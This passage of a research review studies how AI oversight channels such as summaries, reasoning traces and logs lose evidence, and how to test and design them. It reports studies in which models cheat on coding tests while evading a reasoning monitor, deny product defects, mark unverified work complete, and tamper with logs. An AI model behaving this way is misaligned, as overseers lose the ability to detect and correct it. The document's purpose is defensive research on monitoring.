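However, this conclusion depends on Cao's assumption that each piece of feedback concerns a new, independently chosen target, which often doesn't fit oversight. A developer's objection to weakened tests, for example, stays the same from one task to the next, so three judgments of 4 bits each could together provide 12 bits, enough to remove the minimum in this example. The assumption fits better when each task has its own hidden requirement, such as whether this particular customer wanted this particular test changed. Cao doesn't measure how much information real feedback carries, so the formula doesn't yet give a numerical limit for any oversight system.

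### Experiments on training and monitoring

Lang and colleagues' own experiments use tiny simulated tasks, but they cite two 2024 studies as evidence that language models can learn deceptive behavior when evaluators have a partial view or too little time. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) applies Lang and colleagues' model to agents whose evaluators can't assess the whole record.

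Training doesn't always make deception more common. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), a model deceived in 51 percent of cases before further training. When training favored business goals, neither rewards for outcomes nor rewards based on deception clearly raised this rate, though some estimates rose by up to 8 percentage points. In a separate condition, training on dialogues graded for deception raised the success rate of lies from 41 percent to about 77 percent, even when the training was meant to encourage honesty. The experiment varied the reward, so it provides little evidence about the effect of limiting what the overseer sees.

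*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) provides a clearer case of training that defeats a monitor. The researchers trained a small coding model to pass visible tests without being flagged by a monitor that read its reasoning. They then selected a version that cheated in 86 percent of its solutions, meaning that those solutions passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones. The monitor flagged 1.4 percent of the cheating solutions, a lower rate than the 2.9 percent for the others. Because the researchers chose this version for its behavior, the experiment shows that such training can produce this result but doesn't measure how often it does.

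Indirect pressure can also make reasoning harder to monitor. Anwar and colleagues rewarded a larger model for short reasoning, and its average score for complete and readable reasoning on hard science questions fell from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. In another test, they trained a customer-service model on documents that described a monitor and the threat of shutdown but contained no examples of disguised reasoning. The model denied known product defects in 56 percent of relevant cases, and the monitor caught only 40 percent of these denials.

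Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, warn that developers can create this pressure unintentionally. Seeing a model's reasoning may influence raters' preferences, which then shape the reward model. Showing reasoning to users could also push companies to make it look safe. Korbak and colleagues therefore don't recommend for or against showing the reasoning.

### Training reasoning to be informative

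Anwar and colleagues also tried to reverse the damage. For each prompt, they had the model produce several attempts. They rewarded reasoning that made its own output easier to predict than the reasoning from the other attempts did:

reward = [log P(output | its own reasoning) − log(average P(output | reasoning from each attempt))] ÷ length of output

The training focused on the model's least informative reasoning. It also penalized the model if the same reasoning began to lead to different outputs, to discourage it from inventing a private code. The training didn't use verdicts from any monitor, so the model had no particular monitor to learn to evade.

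The table shows results for the cheating coding model. The d′ values are calculated from the published average rates.

| Further training | Solutions that cheat | Correct solutions | Cheating flagged | Other solutions flagged | Monitor's d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 11% | 1.4% | 2.9% | −0.3 |
| Reward for longer reasoning | 64% | 27% | 3.9% | 3.0% | 0.1 |
| Informative reasoning, with penalty | 27% | 49% | 37% | 3.9% | 1.4 |
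| Informative reasoning, no penalty | 11% | 21% | 55% | 20% | 1.0 |

With the penalty, the model cheated less, and the monitor became much better at detecting the remaining cheating. A simple length reward produced reasoning of similar length but barely helped the monitor. Without the penalty, the monitor caught more cheating but raised so many false alarms that it was worse at distinguishing cheating from non-cheating.

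The same method reduced the customer-service model's denials from 56 to 25 percent of relevant cases, and the monitor caught 93 percent of those that remained. On the science questions, it recovered 56 percent of the loss from shortening while keeping 80 percent of the savings in length. It also helped monitors oversee models that the researchers hadn't deliberately damaged. On one test of harmful requests, a monitor's balanced accuracy in predicting whether a response would be safe rose from 64 to 75 percent.

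These results are encouraging, especially because earlier work cited by Anwar and colleagues found only limited and inconsistent gains from directly rewarding a monitor's accuracy. But Anwar and colleagues haven't shown how well the improvement holds up under further training or deliberate attempts at evasion. They also leave long agent tasks to future work, because scoring alternative continuations of those tasks takes a lot of computation. An overseer who sees only a summary of the reasoning might not benefit, since the summary could leave out the added information.

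Korbak and colleagues recommend that developers measure how easy their models' reasoning is to monitor and consider the results when deciding what to train and release. If monitoring becomes harder during training, a developer might return to an earlier version of the model. Korbak and colleagues would also accept reasoning that is slightly harder to monitor if supervising it made the model's behavior much safer.

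## How can a channel be tested for what it hides?

The main objection to judging oversight tools by an ideal observer (in statistics, a Bayes classifier) is that such an observer needs known probability distributions for acceptable and misaligned cases. *Bayes Error Rate Estimation in Difficult Situations* (2025) describes such knowledge as rare in real-world problems. It is especially hard to get for agents' records, because almost every summary of a record is unique and no list of misaligned behaviors can be complete.

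The objection rules out a single figure for how much misalignment a channel hides, but developers can still run narrower tests. They can choose two behaviors, such as weakening a failing test and updating a test because the requirements changed, produce many records of each, and check whether anyone can tell the two behaviors apart through the channel. The results cover only the pairs they chose, so a channel could do well on all of them and still hide a kind of sabotage nobody had thought of. The results also depend on how the developers produced the records.

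Security researchers have faced a similar problem. In website fingerprinting, an eavesdropper guesses which page someone is loading from the size and timing of encrypted packets. Cherubin (2017), in *Bayes, not Naïve*, explains that researchers mostly tested defenses against the best known attacks, which led to an arms race of more than a decade. A defense that withstands known attacks may still fail against new ones. One alternative was to assume an adversary who knows exactly what traffic each page can produce and errs only when several pages produce identical traffic. But then tiny random differences in timing make nearly all traffic look distinguishable.

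Free text causes the same problem. If 1,000 summaries are all worded differently, the formula for total variation distance gives 1, which would indicate perfect detectability, even if a summarizer wrote them all from the same record.

Cherubin instead chose a set of features, such as packet counts, and estimated the lowest error rate any classifier could achieve with them. When the user could visit only pages from a fixed list, this estimate was about 6 percent for ordinary traffic from the Tor browser and 69 percent with the strongest defense. Testers could do the same for summaries, using features such as which files a summary mentions. A reader who notices something outside the chosen features could still make fewer errors than the estimate.

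### A test with matched pairs

A practical test of a channel could have five steps:

1. Name the distinctions that matter, and choose an acceptable counterpart for each misaligned behavior. For a weakened test, the counterpart should be a legitimate test update, because a repair that leaves the tests alone would be too easy to tell apart.
2. Build pairs of records that differ in the decisive step and in as little else as possible. Each pair should involve the same project, the same bug and the same model, and the pairs should cover many projects.
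3. Pass both records through the channel, several times if its output varies.
4. Ask strong readers which view came from the misaligned record. The readers should include experienced developers and several AI models, with ample time and labeled examples to learn from.
5. Give the same readers full records from other pairs and compare the results.

If readers are right 95 percent of the time with full records and 55 percent with summaries, the summaries remove most of the evidence that these readers can use. If they are right 55 percent of the time with both, the test reveals little about the summaries, because the readers could not use the evidence even when they had the full records.

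Readers might also succeed for the wrong reason. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) examines a method that turns a model's internal activations into written explanations. Monitors had to pick the true account of a conversation from a lineup that included false ones. To measure how far the accounts gave themselves away, the researchers repeated the same lineups with shuffled evidence, which no longer belonged to the conversation in question. They used the score with shuffled evidence as a floor:

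normalized gain = (score with the right evidence − floor) ÷ (1 − floor)

Monitors that used the transcript closed 99.7 percent of the gap between the floor and a perfect score, while those that used explanations or raw activations closed at most 18 percent. When the researchers paraphrased the true account, most of the monitors that used explanations or activations no longer had a significant gain, so their earlier success depended on the account's exact wording.

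A comparable check for the payment code is to show readers only the part of each record that comes before the test edit. If they still beat chance, the pairs differ in something besides the edit.

### Forced choice and severity

In a two-alternative forced choice, the reader sees two views, one from an aligned case and one from a misaligned case, and must pick the misaligned one. Readers can't flag both or neither, so a general reluctance to flag cases doesn't affect the result. *Human observer performance on in-plane digital breast tomosynthesis images* used a simple version of this test in which ten people saw two images side by side, one with a simulated signal and one without, and had no time limit.

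Guessing gives 50 percent correct. If the two views are independent draws, the bell-curve model converts a reader's share of correct choices into a sensitivity:

d′ = √2 × z(share correct)

Showing readers both versions of the same repair lets them compare against an honest version of the job, which overseers never have. The comparison helps them find any difference that remains, but it may overstate what overseers would catch. To predict that, testers should also show views one at a time.

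Misaligned behavior also varies in severity. A psychometric function plots readers' performance against the strength of what they are trying to detect, which here is how badly the agent behaved. The table gives invented results for four ways to weaken the bank-transfer test, assuming that d′ rises by 1 per level with full records and by 0.4 with summaries.

| Severity | What the weakened test ignores | Correct with full records | Correct with summaries |
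|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bank transfers under $1 | 76% | 61% |
| 2 | Bank transfers under $100 | 92% | 71% |
| 3 | All bank transfers | 98% | 80% |
| 4 | All payments | Over 99% | 87% |

A common threshold is the level at which readers are right 75 percent of the time. It is about 1 for the full records and 2.4 for the summaries, so people reading the summaries are right less than 75 percent of the time about the two mildest forms of tampering. The levels are only ranks, so a threshold of 2.4 doesn't mean the behavior has to be 2.4 times as bad. With real summaries, accuracy may jump suddenly instead of rising smoothly, for example if the summarizer mentions a test only when the agent deletes it.

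Suryanarayanan, Karellas and colleagues (2004), in *A Perceptual Evaluation of JPEG 2000 Image Compression for Digital Mammography*, measured curves like these for compressed breast X-rays. They X-rayed a plate containing tiny gold disks of different widths and thicknesses, then compressed the images at ratios of 10:1, 20:1 and 30:1. Seven observers had to say which of four corners of a square contained a disk, guessing if they couldn't see it. Disk thickness served as the measure of severity, because thinner disks are fainter.

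Suryanarayanan and colleagues fitted 84 curves, one for each combination of observer, disk width and compression ratio. For disks 0.63 and 0.8 millimeters wide, compression up to 20:1 made no significant difference to the thickness observers needed to see them. For disks 1 millimeter wide, observers needed thicker disks even at 10:1. The researchers suggest that the smaller disks were already so hard to see that moderate compression made little difference, but they also suspect that the curves may have fitted the 1-millimeter data less well.

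### When readers do no better than chance

If readers beat chance and the pairs don't leak the answer in some other way, the view must contain useful evidence. If readers fail, the evidence may be missing, or nobody in the test may have known how to use it, because the best reader's score is only a lower bound on the ideal observer's.

*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* attributes a real monitor's shortfall to two problems. The monitor may misunderstand how the agent's reasoning leads to its output, or it may understand the output but misjudge whether the output has the property in question. The first problem is worst when a model disguises its reasoning. The paper cites a finding that a model trained to disguise its reasoning is best monitored by a copy of itself, so it makes sense to include a copy of the agent among the readers.

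A weak reader can easily mislead testers about a channel. Li and colleagues gave a jury of AI models a reference answer, but for one of the models it judged, the jury chose the right one of three labels only 42 percent of the time. Always answering "correct" would have been right 53 percent of the time. Two human experts with the same material agreed moderately well with each other (a Cohen's kappa of 0.56), while the jury agreed much less with either expert (about 0.15). Someone who had tested only the jury might have concluded that the material was uninformative.

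Readers can do better after a channel has removed information. In *High-Performance Wavelet Compression for Mammography* (Kallergi, Lucier and colleagues, 2006), three radiologists examined 500 mammograms in their original form and after compression at ratios between 14:1 and 2,051:1. They located lesions about 6 percent more accurately on the compressed images. Compression could not have helped an ideal observer, but the discarded part looked much like random noise, so removing it may have made the lesions easier for people to see. Readers' scores therefore don't measure how much information a view contains.

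Small samples make chance performance still harder to interpret. If readers get 50 of 100 choices right, their true accuracy could plausibly be from 40 to 60 percent. If they are only guessing, a test needs about 620 independent choices to have an 80 percent chance of ruling out a true accuracy of 55 percent. An accuracy of 55 percent would still matter, because weak evidence can add up over many sessions.

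### Proving that a difference is gone

Testers don't always need readers to show that a channel hides a difference. If the channel always produces the same output from the same record, they can run both records of a pair through it and compare the outputs. If the outputs are identical, as with the score of 40 out of 40 for records A and B, the channel has removed the difference between the records. The comparison has to include everything the overseer receives, and the result applies only to that pair.

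When a channel's output varies at random, testers can compare what goes into it, since one matching output doesn't prove that the channel hides the difference between two records. For example, if a summarizer receives only the last 20 steps and these are the same in both records, its summaries have the same distribution for both, however capable it is. The observability bound for agents that haven't yet read the decisive fact rests on the same reasoning.

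Partial losses are easier to measure if the channel passes through a small, fixed format. Suppose a summarizer fills in a form with four yes-or-no questions and a second model turns the form into prose. The form can be filled in only 16 ways, so testers can count how often each occurs for the two kinds of record and estimate the total variation distance. The prose can't preserve more of the difference than the form does, so the estimate is also an approximate upper limit for the prose, a limit that tests with readers can't provide.

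### Compressed medical images

Medical imaging offers a precedent for such tests. Hospitals compress images to save storage space, and lossy compression permanently discards some detail. One way to set a limit is to find the compression ratio at which viewers start to notice the loss. In *Assessment of visually lossless irreversible image compression*, four of five observers began to notice degradation in chest X-rays at ratios between 8:1 and 16:1. *Determining optimal medical image compression* reports that expert viewers could not reliably distinguish compressed images from originals at ratios of roughly 15:1 or less.

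This criterion is of little use for oversight, because anybody can tell a one-page summary from a half-million-word log. A better test is how well people can do a particular job with the shorter version, which researchers call task-based assessment. The choice of task matters, as *Influence of study design on digital pathology image quality evaluation* argues. Pathologists in that study were significantly worse at finding abnormal structures in cells when the images were compressed, although some earlier studies of other diagnostic tasks had found no loss of accuracy.

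Asking people whether an image is good enough is a poor substitute for testing what they can find in it. In *Perceived Sufficiency of Full-Field Digital Mammograms*, readers judged about 97 percent of mammograms compressed at 20:1 sufficient for comparison with the next year's images, the same share as with lossless compression. The study used a sound noninferiority design, which tests whether a loss is smaller than a margin fixed in advance. But it recorded readers' impressions and did not test whether they found lesions.

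Kohzai, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026) did measure detection in *Effect of Irreversible Compression on the Pulmonary Nodule Detection Rate*. They took chest X-rays of 335 patients who had undergone surgery for lung nodules and made two compressed copies of each. Commercial AI software then searched all three versions for nodules. Two radiologists, who didn't know the compression ratios, compared the software's findings with CT scans. The d′ values in the table are calculated from the published rates.

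| Compression | Nodules detected | False-positive rate | Approximate d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 188 of 335 (56.1%) | 13% | 1.28 |
| 10:1 | 184 of 335 (54.9%) | 13% | 1.25 |
| 50:1 | 175 of 335 (52.2%) | 10% | 1.34 |

The drop in detection at 50:1 was statistically significant, and Kohzai and colleagues conclude that images compressed this much are unsuitable for the software. But false positives also fell, and the estimated d′ did not fall. The software may just have become less likely to mark anything as a nodule, in which case a lower threshold could recover the missed ones. The d′ values are rough because the study included no patients without nodules, so a true false-alarm rate could not be calculated.

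The software was also poor at finding faint, hazy nodules. It detected only 8 of 46 in the uncompressed images and 7 of 46 at each compression ratio. We can't tell from this whether compression removed evidence of these nodules, because the software hardly used that evidence even in the uncompressed images.

Two earlier studies with human readers show that the type of test can change the result. Cook, Insana and colleagues (1994), in *Assessment of low-contrast detectability for compressed digital chest images*, added simulated nodules to 100 normal chest X-rays and tested detection with a two-alternative forced choice. Compression reduced detection in every case they tested. Cook, Insana and colleagues (1995), in *Further investigation into the effects of lossy compression using free-response methodology*, had six observers search freely for 372 simulated nodules in 51 images. At the same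 compression settings, which averaged 15:1, overall performance did not fall, but observers did worse on the faintest nodules.

Observers tended to ignore the faintest nodules in all the images, compressed or not, so the loss hardly affected the overall result. Forced choice probably helps reveal such losses because it makes people use weak evidence that they would otherwise ignore. If a test of an oversight channel reports only an average over all kinds of misbehavior, it could likewise miss a loss that affects the subtlest cases.

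### Measuring efficiency with fused images

In *The effect of multispectral image fusion enhancement on human efficiency* (2017), Bittner, Schill and colleagues measured how efficiently people use fused images, which combine pictures from two kinds of camera, such as ordinary and thermal. People often assume that a fused image is at least as good as either source.

The 28 participants saw a ring with a gap, hidden in random visual noise, for half a second. They had to say which of eight directions the gap faced, so guessing would be right one time in eight. The researchers tested six camera pairs and seven methods of combining their images. For each kind of image, they varied the contrast over 350 trials and fitted a psychometric function to find the contrast energy at which a person was right half the time.

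The researchers could calculate the ideal observer's performance exactly, because each kind of image had only 80 possible pictures and they had added the noise themselves. On each trial, the ideal observer computed how likely the noisy image was under each of the eight directions and chose the most likely direction. Efficiency was the ideal observer's threshold divided by the person's.

Fused images were not consistently better than images from a single camera, and no fusion method was always best. The choice of cameras mattered more than the fusion method. For one pair of cameras, the method that preserved the most information for the ideal observer produced the images people used least efficiently. If the researchers had compared only the ideal observer's results, they would have recommended the wrong method. A designer who merges logs, summaries and scores into one dashboard could make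 the same mistake by measuring only how much information the dashboard preserves.

Such a calculation is much harder for real medical scans. *Application of Ideal Observer for Thresholded Data in Search Task* notes that ideal observers require heavy computation and that large studies with radiologists take too much time, so researchers build computer models to predict how experts would perform. AI monitors could similarly be used to predict how well people would perform with an oversight channel, if testers check the monitors against people.

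### Planted cases, labels and false alarms

Matched pairs usually require testers to plant the misbehavior, which may be more blatant than real misbehavior or written in a recognizable style. Radiologists have the same difficulty with simulated nodules. In *Comparison of observer performance for real and simulated nodules in chest radiography*, Samei, Flynn and colleagues (1996) noted that studies often used simulated nodules although nobody had investigated whether they were equivalent to real ones. Testers of oversight channels can mix planted records with natural ones from past incidents and ask readers to tell them apart. If readers can, the planted records need to be more realistic.

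The test also needs correct labels, and models are unreliable at providing them. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) describes three benchmarks for monitoring agents in which two human reviewers checked the labels and agreed on 92 to 94 percent of them. In one benchmark, human review left only 322 of 484 model-generated labels unchanged, so about a third were wrong by the reviewers' standard.

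When a model judges the results, testers should compare a sample of its verdicts with human ones. In *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026), a person labeled 120 cases without seeing the monitor's verdicts. The sample included extra cases that the monitor had passed, since misses were the main concern. The person and the monitor agreed on 88 percent of cases, with a kappa of 0.73. This was far better agreement than in the study of coding agents' self-reports, where the adjudicator failed a similar check. All 120 cases involved a real influence on the model's answer, so the researchers had to measure false alarms separately.

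Even careful human labels may not be good enough for long because, as Li and colleagues point out, agreement with people can't certify a monitor that is better than people. For such a monitor, testers need independent evidence, such as running a reported attack to see whether it works. In the payment example, they could run the original bank-transfer test on the agent's code. Reference answers need checking too, since some of the official answers to Yeadon and colleagues' physics questions were wrong.

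Testers should also compare channels at the same false-alarm rate. Otherwise, one channel may seem better only because readers flag more cases with it. Testers should set the threshold on one set of records and measure performance on another. Measuring a low false-alarm rate takes many acceptable records. If readers raise no false alarms on 300 of them, the true rate could still be as high as 1 percent, which would mean nine or ten mistaken flags a month for the payment team. Adding readers doesn't replace adding records, because five people judging the same 20 pairs don't provide 100 independent results.

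### Problems with current monitorability tests

Some of OpenAI's monitorability evaluations test whether a monitor can detect a hint's influence on a model's answer. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) explains why these tests can't provide a correct label for each response.

Suppose a model gives answer B in 20 percent of runs without a hint and in 50 percent of runs with a hint toward B. In 100 runs with the hint, 50 give answer B. The model would have chosen B in about 20 of these anyway, so the hint accounts for at least 30, but nobody can tell which 30. The minimum share due to the hint is:

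(rate with hint − rate without hint) ÷ rate with hint = (50 − 20) ÷ 50 = 60 percent

The monitor therefore gets a perfect score if it reports the hint's influence in any 30 of the 50 runs, even if some are the wrong runs. The tests also rarely include runs known to be free of influence, because a hint toward B might also have affected a run that ended with C. Without such runs, testers can't measure false alarms reliably. Matched pairs avoid both problems when the question is whether an agent took a particular step, but they don't show why it did so.

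Bürger and colleagues also show that success in one setting may not carry over to another. Earlier researchers had argued that a model's reasoning becomes monitorable when the model needs it to reach the answer. Bürger and colleagues tested this with hard medical diagnoses that models almost never got right without reasoning. The patient's sex influenced at least 19 percent of the correct answers, and another clinical attribute at least 24 percent, but the reasoning almost never mentioned either influence. They suspect an influence becomes visible only if the model has to spend many consecutive steps on it.

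A perfect score can also be uninformative. In one of Li and colleagues' tests, a monitor with access to the reasoning and the correct answer correctly classified all 22 cases as changed or unchanged by a hint. A rule using only the model's final answer would have done equally well, so the test didn't show that the reasoning helped. Li and colleagues propose that researchers state, for every claim about monitoring, what property the monitor was looking for, what evidence it had, and which links between the model and the verdict they tested and which they assumed.

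Tests of whether an agent cheated are closer to real oversight, but their labels can also be wrong. Evaluators may set a coding task that they believe is impossible without cheating and count every success as cheating. If a capable model finds an honest solution, a monitor that correctly lets it pass is scored as having missed a case of cheating.

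## How should an oversight interface be designed to keep differences visible?

A designer can test a channel with matched pairs to find which differences its view loses. Restoring all of them would require showing the whole record, so the designer has to choose which differences matter most and how to present them so that an overseer has time to review them.

### Choosing a view under a time limit

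The designer needs a named list of distinctions, such as weakened tests versus honest test updates, and a limit on reading time. Tests then give the reader's sensitivity (d′) on each distinction for each candidate view. One rule is to pick the view with the best worst case:

best view = the one with the highest minimum d′ across the list, among views that take at most T minutes to read

The table compares two views that each take five minutes, using invented values.

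| View | Weakened test | Tests never run | Customer data sent outside | Average d′ | Lowest d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code changes and test output | 3.0 | 2.4 | 0 | 1.8 | 0 |
| Facts computed from the log | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.4 |

The code changes work better than the computed facts on average. A reader who flags 5 percent of good sessions would catch about 91 percent of weakened tests using the code changes, compared with 44 percent using the computed facts. But the same reader would catch only 5 percent of the data leaks using the code changes, which is no better than guessing, compared with 40 percent using the computed facts.

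A weighted average is the right measure if the designer knows how common and how harmful each kind of misbehavior is. Designers seldom know either for rare kinds. An agent evading detection could also choose whichever kind the view hides, which is a reason to look at the worst case.

Judging each view by the distinction it preserves worst works poorly when no practical view preserves one of the distinctions. For example, it may be impossible to tell from any short view whether an agent weakened a test on purpose or by mistake, so every view would score near zero. It makes more sense to record that distinction as a known blind spot and compare the views on the rest.

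### Facts computed from the log

A program can use the log to list the files that changed, the tests that changed and any irreversible commands, regardless of what the agent chooses to mention in its closing message. This corrects for omissions and neutral wording in that message. In the payment example, "one test changed, one check removed" would appear however the agent described its work.

Designers need to choose the rules behind these fields carefully. *Soei* (Khan and Kumar K S, 2026) describes a prototype that turns coding agents' logs into a compact record of events and counts an edit only once the log confirms that it succeeded. In 45 real sessions, 40 of 3,548 requested edits (1.1 percent) failed or never finished. A view that counted requests would have shown all 40 as changes to the project.

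Computing whether an agent had checked its own work was harder. The agent changed code in 893 exchanges, and the first version of the rules found no check after the last edit in 42 percent of them. Khan then read samples by hand and found that the rules missed informal checks, such as importing the new code to see if it loads. Formal tests made up only 4.5 percent of all checks. The fourth version of the rules put the share of unchecked exchanges at 25 percent, so the first version would have sent an overseer to many sessions with nothing wrong.

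Warnings can also work in tests but raise false alarms in practice. In *Parsing the Stream*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) ran simple detectors on 30 artificial records and found all 48 planted problems without a false alarm. On real work, their warning about excessive tool use also fired on runs where heavy tool use was justified.

### Claims with their evidence attached

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich recommend treating claims about actions and claims about outcomes differently in an agent's report. The interface can link a claim about an action, such as "I changed the retry code", to the edit. It has to link a claim about an outcome, such as "All tests pass", to the action that verified it. If the log contains no such action, the interface can mark the claim as unverified, which exposes checks that the agent reported but never ran.

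Unverified claims seem to be common. After correcting for errors in their rules, Khan and Kumar K S estimate that 23.4 percent of the code-changing exchanges ended without an independent check (95 percent confidence interval: 17.1 to 35.7 percent). Agents marked 322 to-do items complete after editing files, 186 of them (57.8 percent) with no check between the edit and the mark. All the sessions came from Khan's own work with one coding product, so other teams' rates could be quite different. The log doesn't record any testing that Khan did by hand outside the agent.

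Soei would still not reveal the problem in the payment example. The prototype records that a check ran but not whether it passed. Recording the result would not help, because the agent in record B ran the tests after its last edit and all 40 passed, so both repairs would count as verified. For a reviewer to tell the repairs apart, the link has to lead to the test run and also show that the agent changed one of those tests before running them.

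Evidence for a claim can look sound and still be irrelevant. In one case in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, checks of a connection to an outside service passed by reusing a stored response, without making a live request. After the researchers gave OpenAI's coding agent Codex a review step that traces conclusions to their sources, it told the user that nobody had tested the live connection. Codex disclosed the main problem in all five cases with the review step and in none without it. The paper's account of these cases doesn't report how often the step would raise needless questions in ordinary work.

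The same researchers ran a larger test that resembles record B. They made five changes to the documented behavior of each of 100 software projects without breaking the existing tests, then asked eight AI models to find the changes. When the evidence was organized by behavior and linked to its source, GPT-5.6 Sol's score for locating the changed lines rose from 0.46 to 0.67, but its score for explaining what had changed stayed at 0.60.

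### The full record one click away

If each summary links to the complete record, a suspicious overseer can find what the summary left out. *HANSEL* (2026), a paper on checking the work of web-browsing agents, gives the example of an agent that claims in its summary to have found a product meeting every requirement, when it had failed to apply the right filters and missed a better match. The user can discover this only by checking what the agent did. But full logs can overwhelm people, so the link should open at the relevant step.

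*Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that gives an AI reader summaries along with access to the original records. One agent writes a report on each task and an overview of all the reports. A second agent, which improves the tools and instructions of a coding agent, starts from the overview and can open the original records to check a claim. After ten rounds, the coding agent's success rate on a set of command-line tasks had risen from 69.7 to 77.0 percent. This result shows that the second agent could use the layered reports, but not how much the original records contributed.

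Layers can help with long reasoning too. *REASONINGLENS* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) turns a reasoning trace into a map of its main moves, such as splitting up the problem or backtracking, and readers can open each move to see the details. An AI auditor labels suspected errors. On 130 traces, its overall F1 score ranged from 66 to 82 out of 100, depending on the model behind it. For logical errors, the score was only 35 to 60, mostly because the auditor missed more than half of them. An overseer who opened only the labeled parts would miss those errors too.

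Keeping full records takes storage space and creates privacy risks. A larger weakness is that a link to them doesn't help an overseer who sees no reason to click it, so the first screen should show the facts most likely to raise suspicion.

### Marks for missing content and counts of rare events

A truncated view can look complete, as Pakhomov and Nijkamp found while building a system that reads an agent's log as it grows and keeps a running account of the work. One version displayed only the last 40 of about 61 values, so the agent that relied on it calculated wrong totals. Another labeled its list "complete" after the system had dropped some entries. Their eleven requirements for such systems therefore include never cutting content silently.

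An oversight interface should also label each total with what it covers. In one test, an agent had to add up numbers from 120 files, and the system showed it a running total. The total was correct in all 30 runs, but in five of them the agent added the last number again because it couldn't tell that the total already included it. The researchers then added a line stating which files the total covered. With that line, the agent succeeded in all five runs when they were repeated, and in 29 of 30 when the whole set was repeated.

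These readers were AI models, but people could easily make the same mistake. An overseer who reads "no test changes found" needs to know whether the program searched all 59 steps or only the last 20. The interface can show this in one line, such as "39 steps not searched", but overseers may stop noticing the line if it appears on every view.

Dashboards also need a count of rare events beside the average, such as "sessions with a removed check: 3", because the average alone would hide them. The designer has to choose those events in advance, so a "lowest scores this month" list is useful for finding sessions that went wrong in ways nobody anticipated.

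Pakhomov and Nijkamp also measured how well AI readers answered questions about 12 real sessions. With the system's view, two Claude models scored 0.85 and 0.87 out of 1. With the last 100,000 characters of the raw log, the stronger model scored 0.48 and needed about 14 times as many tokens. This excerpt was good enough for finding the user's latest request but poor for listing every file the agent had touched.

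However, the researchers designed the questions together with the view, which displays the answers by name. The experiment shows that a compact view can provide answers to the questions it was built for using few resources, but not how often an overseer would need other information. In a related task where the order of the numbers mattered, agents using the system's totals succeeded in 3 of 10 runs, compared with 6 of 10 for agents with the full history. The difference could be chance, but a plain sum can't help answer a question about order.

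When an AI model extracts values from prose, the system checks that each value appears word for word in the source. The researchers added this check after a model invented a value of 41, which made a total wrong. It catches fabricated values but not omissions, misinterpretations or values attributed to the wrong source. For example, it would accept "All 40 tests pass" in record B because those words appear in the log.

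### A channel the agent can't write to

All these measures depend on the log, and agents can often alter their logs. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) reports that most agents write to a simple file that a malicious tool could overwrite. It recommends storage that only allows new entries or that reveals tampering. Soei reveals tampering by computing a short code, called a hash, from each entry and the hash of the entry before it. Changing one entry makes every later hash wrong. The resulting file was a fifth the size of the original logs, and when the researchers altered one entry as a test, the change was detected. The hashes can't reveal events that the software never logged.

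To see actions that the agent's own log leaves out, the overseer needs a source outside the agent. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) runs agents in an isolated virtual machine and records which programs start, which files they open and which computers they contact. If an agent runs a script that reads a user's private keys and uploads them, the agent's log may show only one successful command, while the outside record shows both the reading and the upload.

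Bühler and colleagues examined 88 combinations of task and model in which all three runs passed every test. In 16 of them (18 percent), the agent did something unrelated to the task in at least one run, and in 6 it read the files used for grading. In a separate test with malicious instructions, the monitor detected 14 of the 18 attacks that agents carried out and raised no alarm in the 32 other runs. The researchers found no significant slowdown, but their comparison could have detected only a large one.

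In all four misses, a script added an attacker's address to the project's settings. The settings were inside the folder where the agent had permission to write, so no rule applied. Weakening a test also changes a file inside that folder. The outside record would list the edited test file in record B, but the monitor would raise no alert, so what the monitor records needs to appear in the overseer's view as well as trigger alerts.

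*From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) describes a research tool that logs every file change and the full text sent to the model before each call, without exposing the logging extension to the agent. A reviewer can then see what information the agent had at each step, which matters when judging whether a mistake was honest.

An outside record becomes more useful when software compares it with the agent's account. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Vispute and Kadam, 2026) proposes that agents fill in a form for each step with their intention, observations and conclusions. Three interceptors separately log tool calls, shell commands and file changes in a folder that the agent can read but not modify. A program then compares the two records and produces a fidelity score between 0 and 1. The comparison is meant to catch errors such as one in which an agent reported searching the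 Montreal region but had searched Ashburn.

Vispute and Kadam have outlined an evaluation but not yet published results. The interceptors also can't confirm that the agent's stated intentions are its real ones. A single fidelity score could hide the mismatches an overseer most needs to see, because one concealed action among 200 might lower it by only half a percentage point. The view should therefore list mismatches individually.

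### Looking up a fact before approval

Sometimes the record doesn't yet contain the fact an overseer needs, so displaying the record differently wouldn't help. For example, an overseer approving an edit to a test can't tell whether the edit is legitimate without knowing whether the requirements changed. The approval screen could look up the latest approved requirement and display it beside the edit, or show that none was found.

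Vispute and Kadam's records include one such fact from the start, namely who authorized the agent to act and which permissions it received. In another of the Codex cases, the plan was to improve two measures, but it didn't specify which mattered more. The review step made Codex ask the user, who chose accuracy. Lookups and questions take time, so it makes sense to require them mainly for actions that are hard to reverse or that change how the overseer will judge the work, such as editing a test.

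### Reading some records in full

Every measure so far depends on someone knowing what to look for. Reading complete records chosen at random can reveal problems that nobody anticipated.

Suppose a share b of sessions is bad and the reader catches a share h of the bad sessions they read. The chance of catching none in n random sessions is (1 − b × h)^n. For a 95 percent chance of catching at least one, that has to fall to 5 percent:

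n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − b × h)

If 1 percent of sessions are bad and the reader catches 90 percent of those, n is about 332. The reader would expect three or four bad sessions among those 332 sessions. At the payment team's base rate of 5 percent, 66 sessions are enough, but at 0.1 percent n rises to about 3,300. A hurried reader who catches only half of the bad sessions would need about 600 sessions at a 1 percent base rate.

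If a reader who actually catches 90 percent of bad sessions finds none in 332 randomly chosen sessions, the overseer can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of all sessions are bad.

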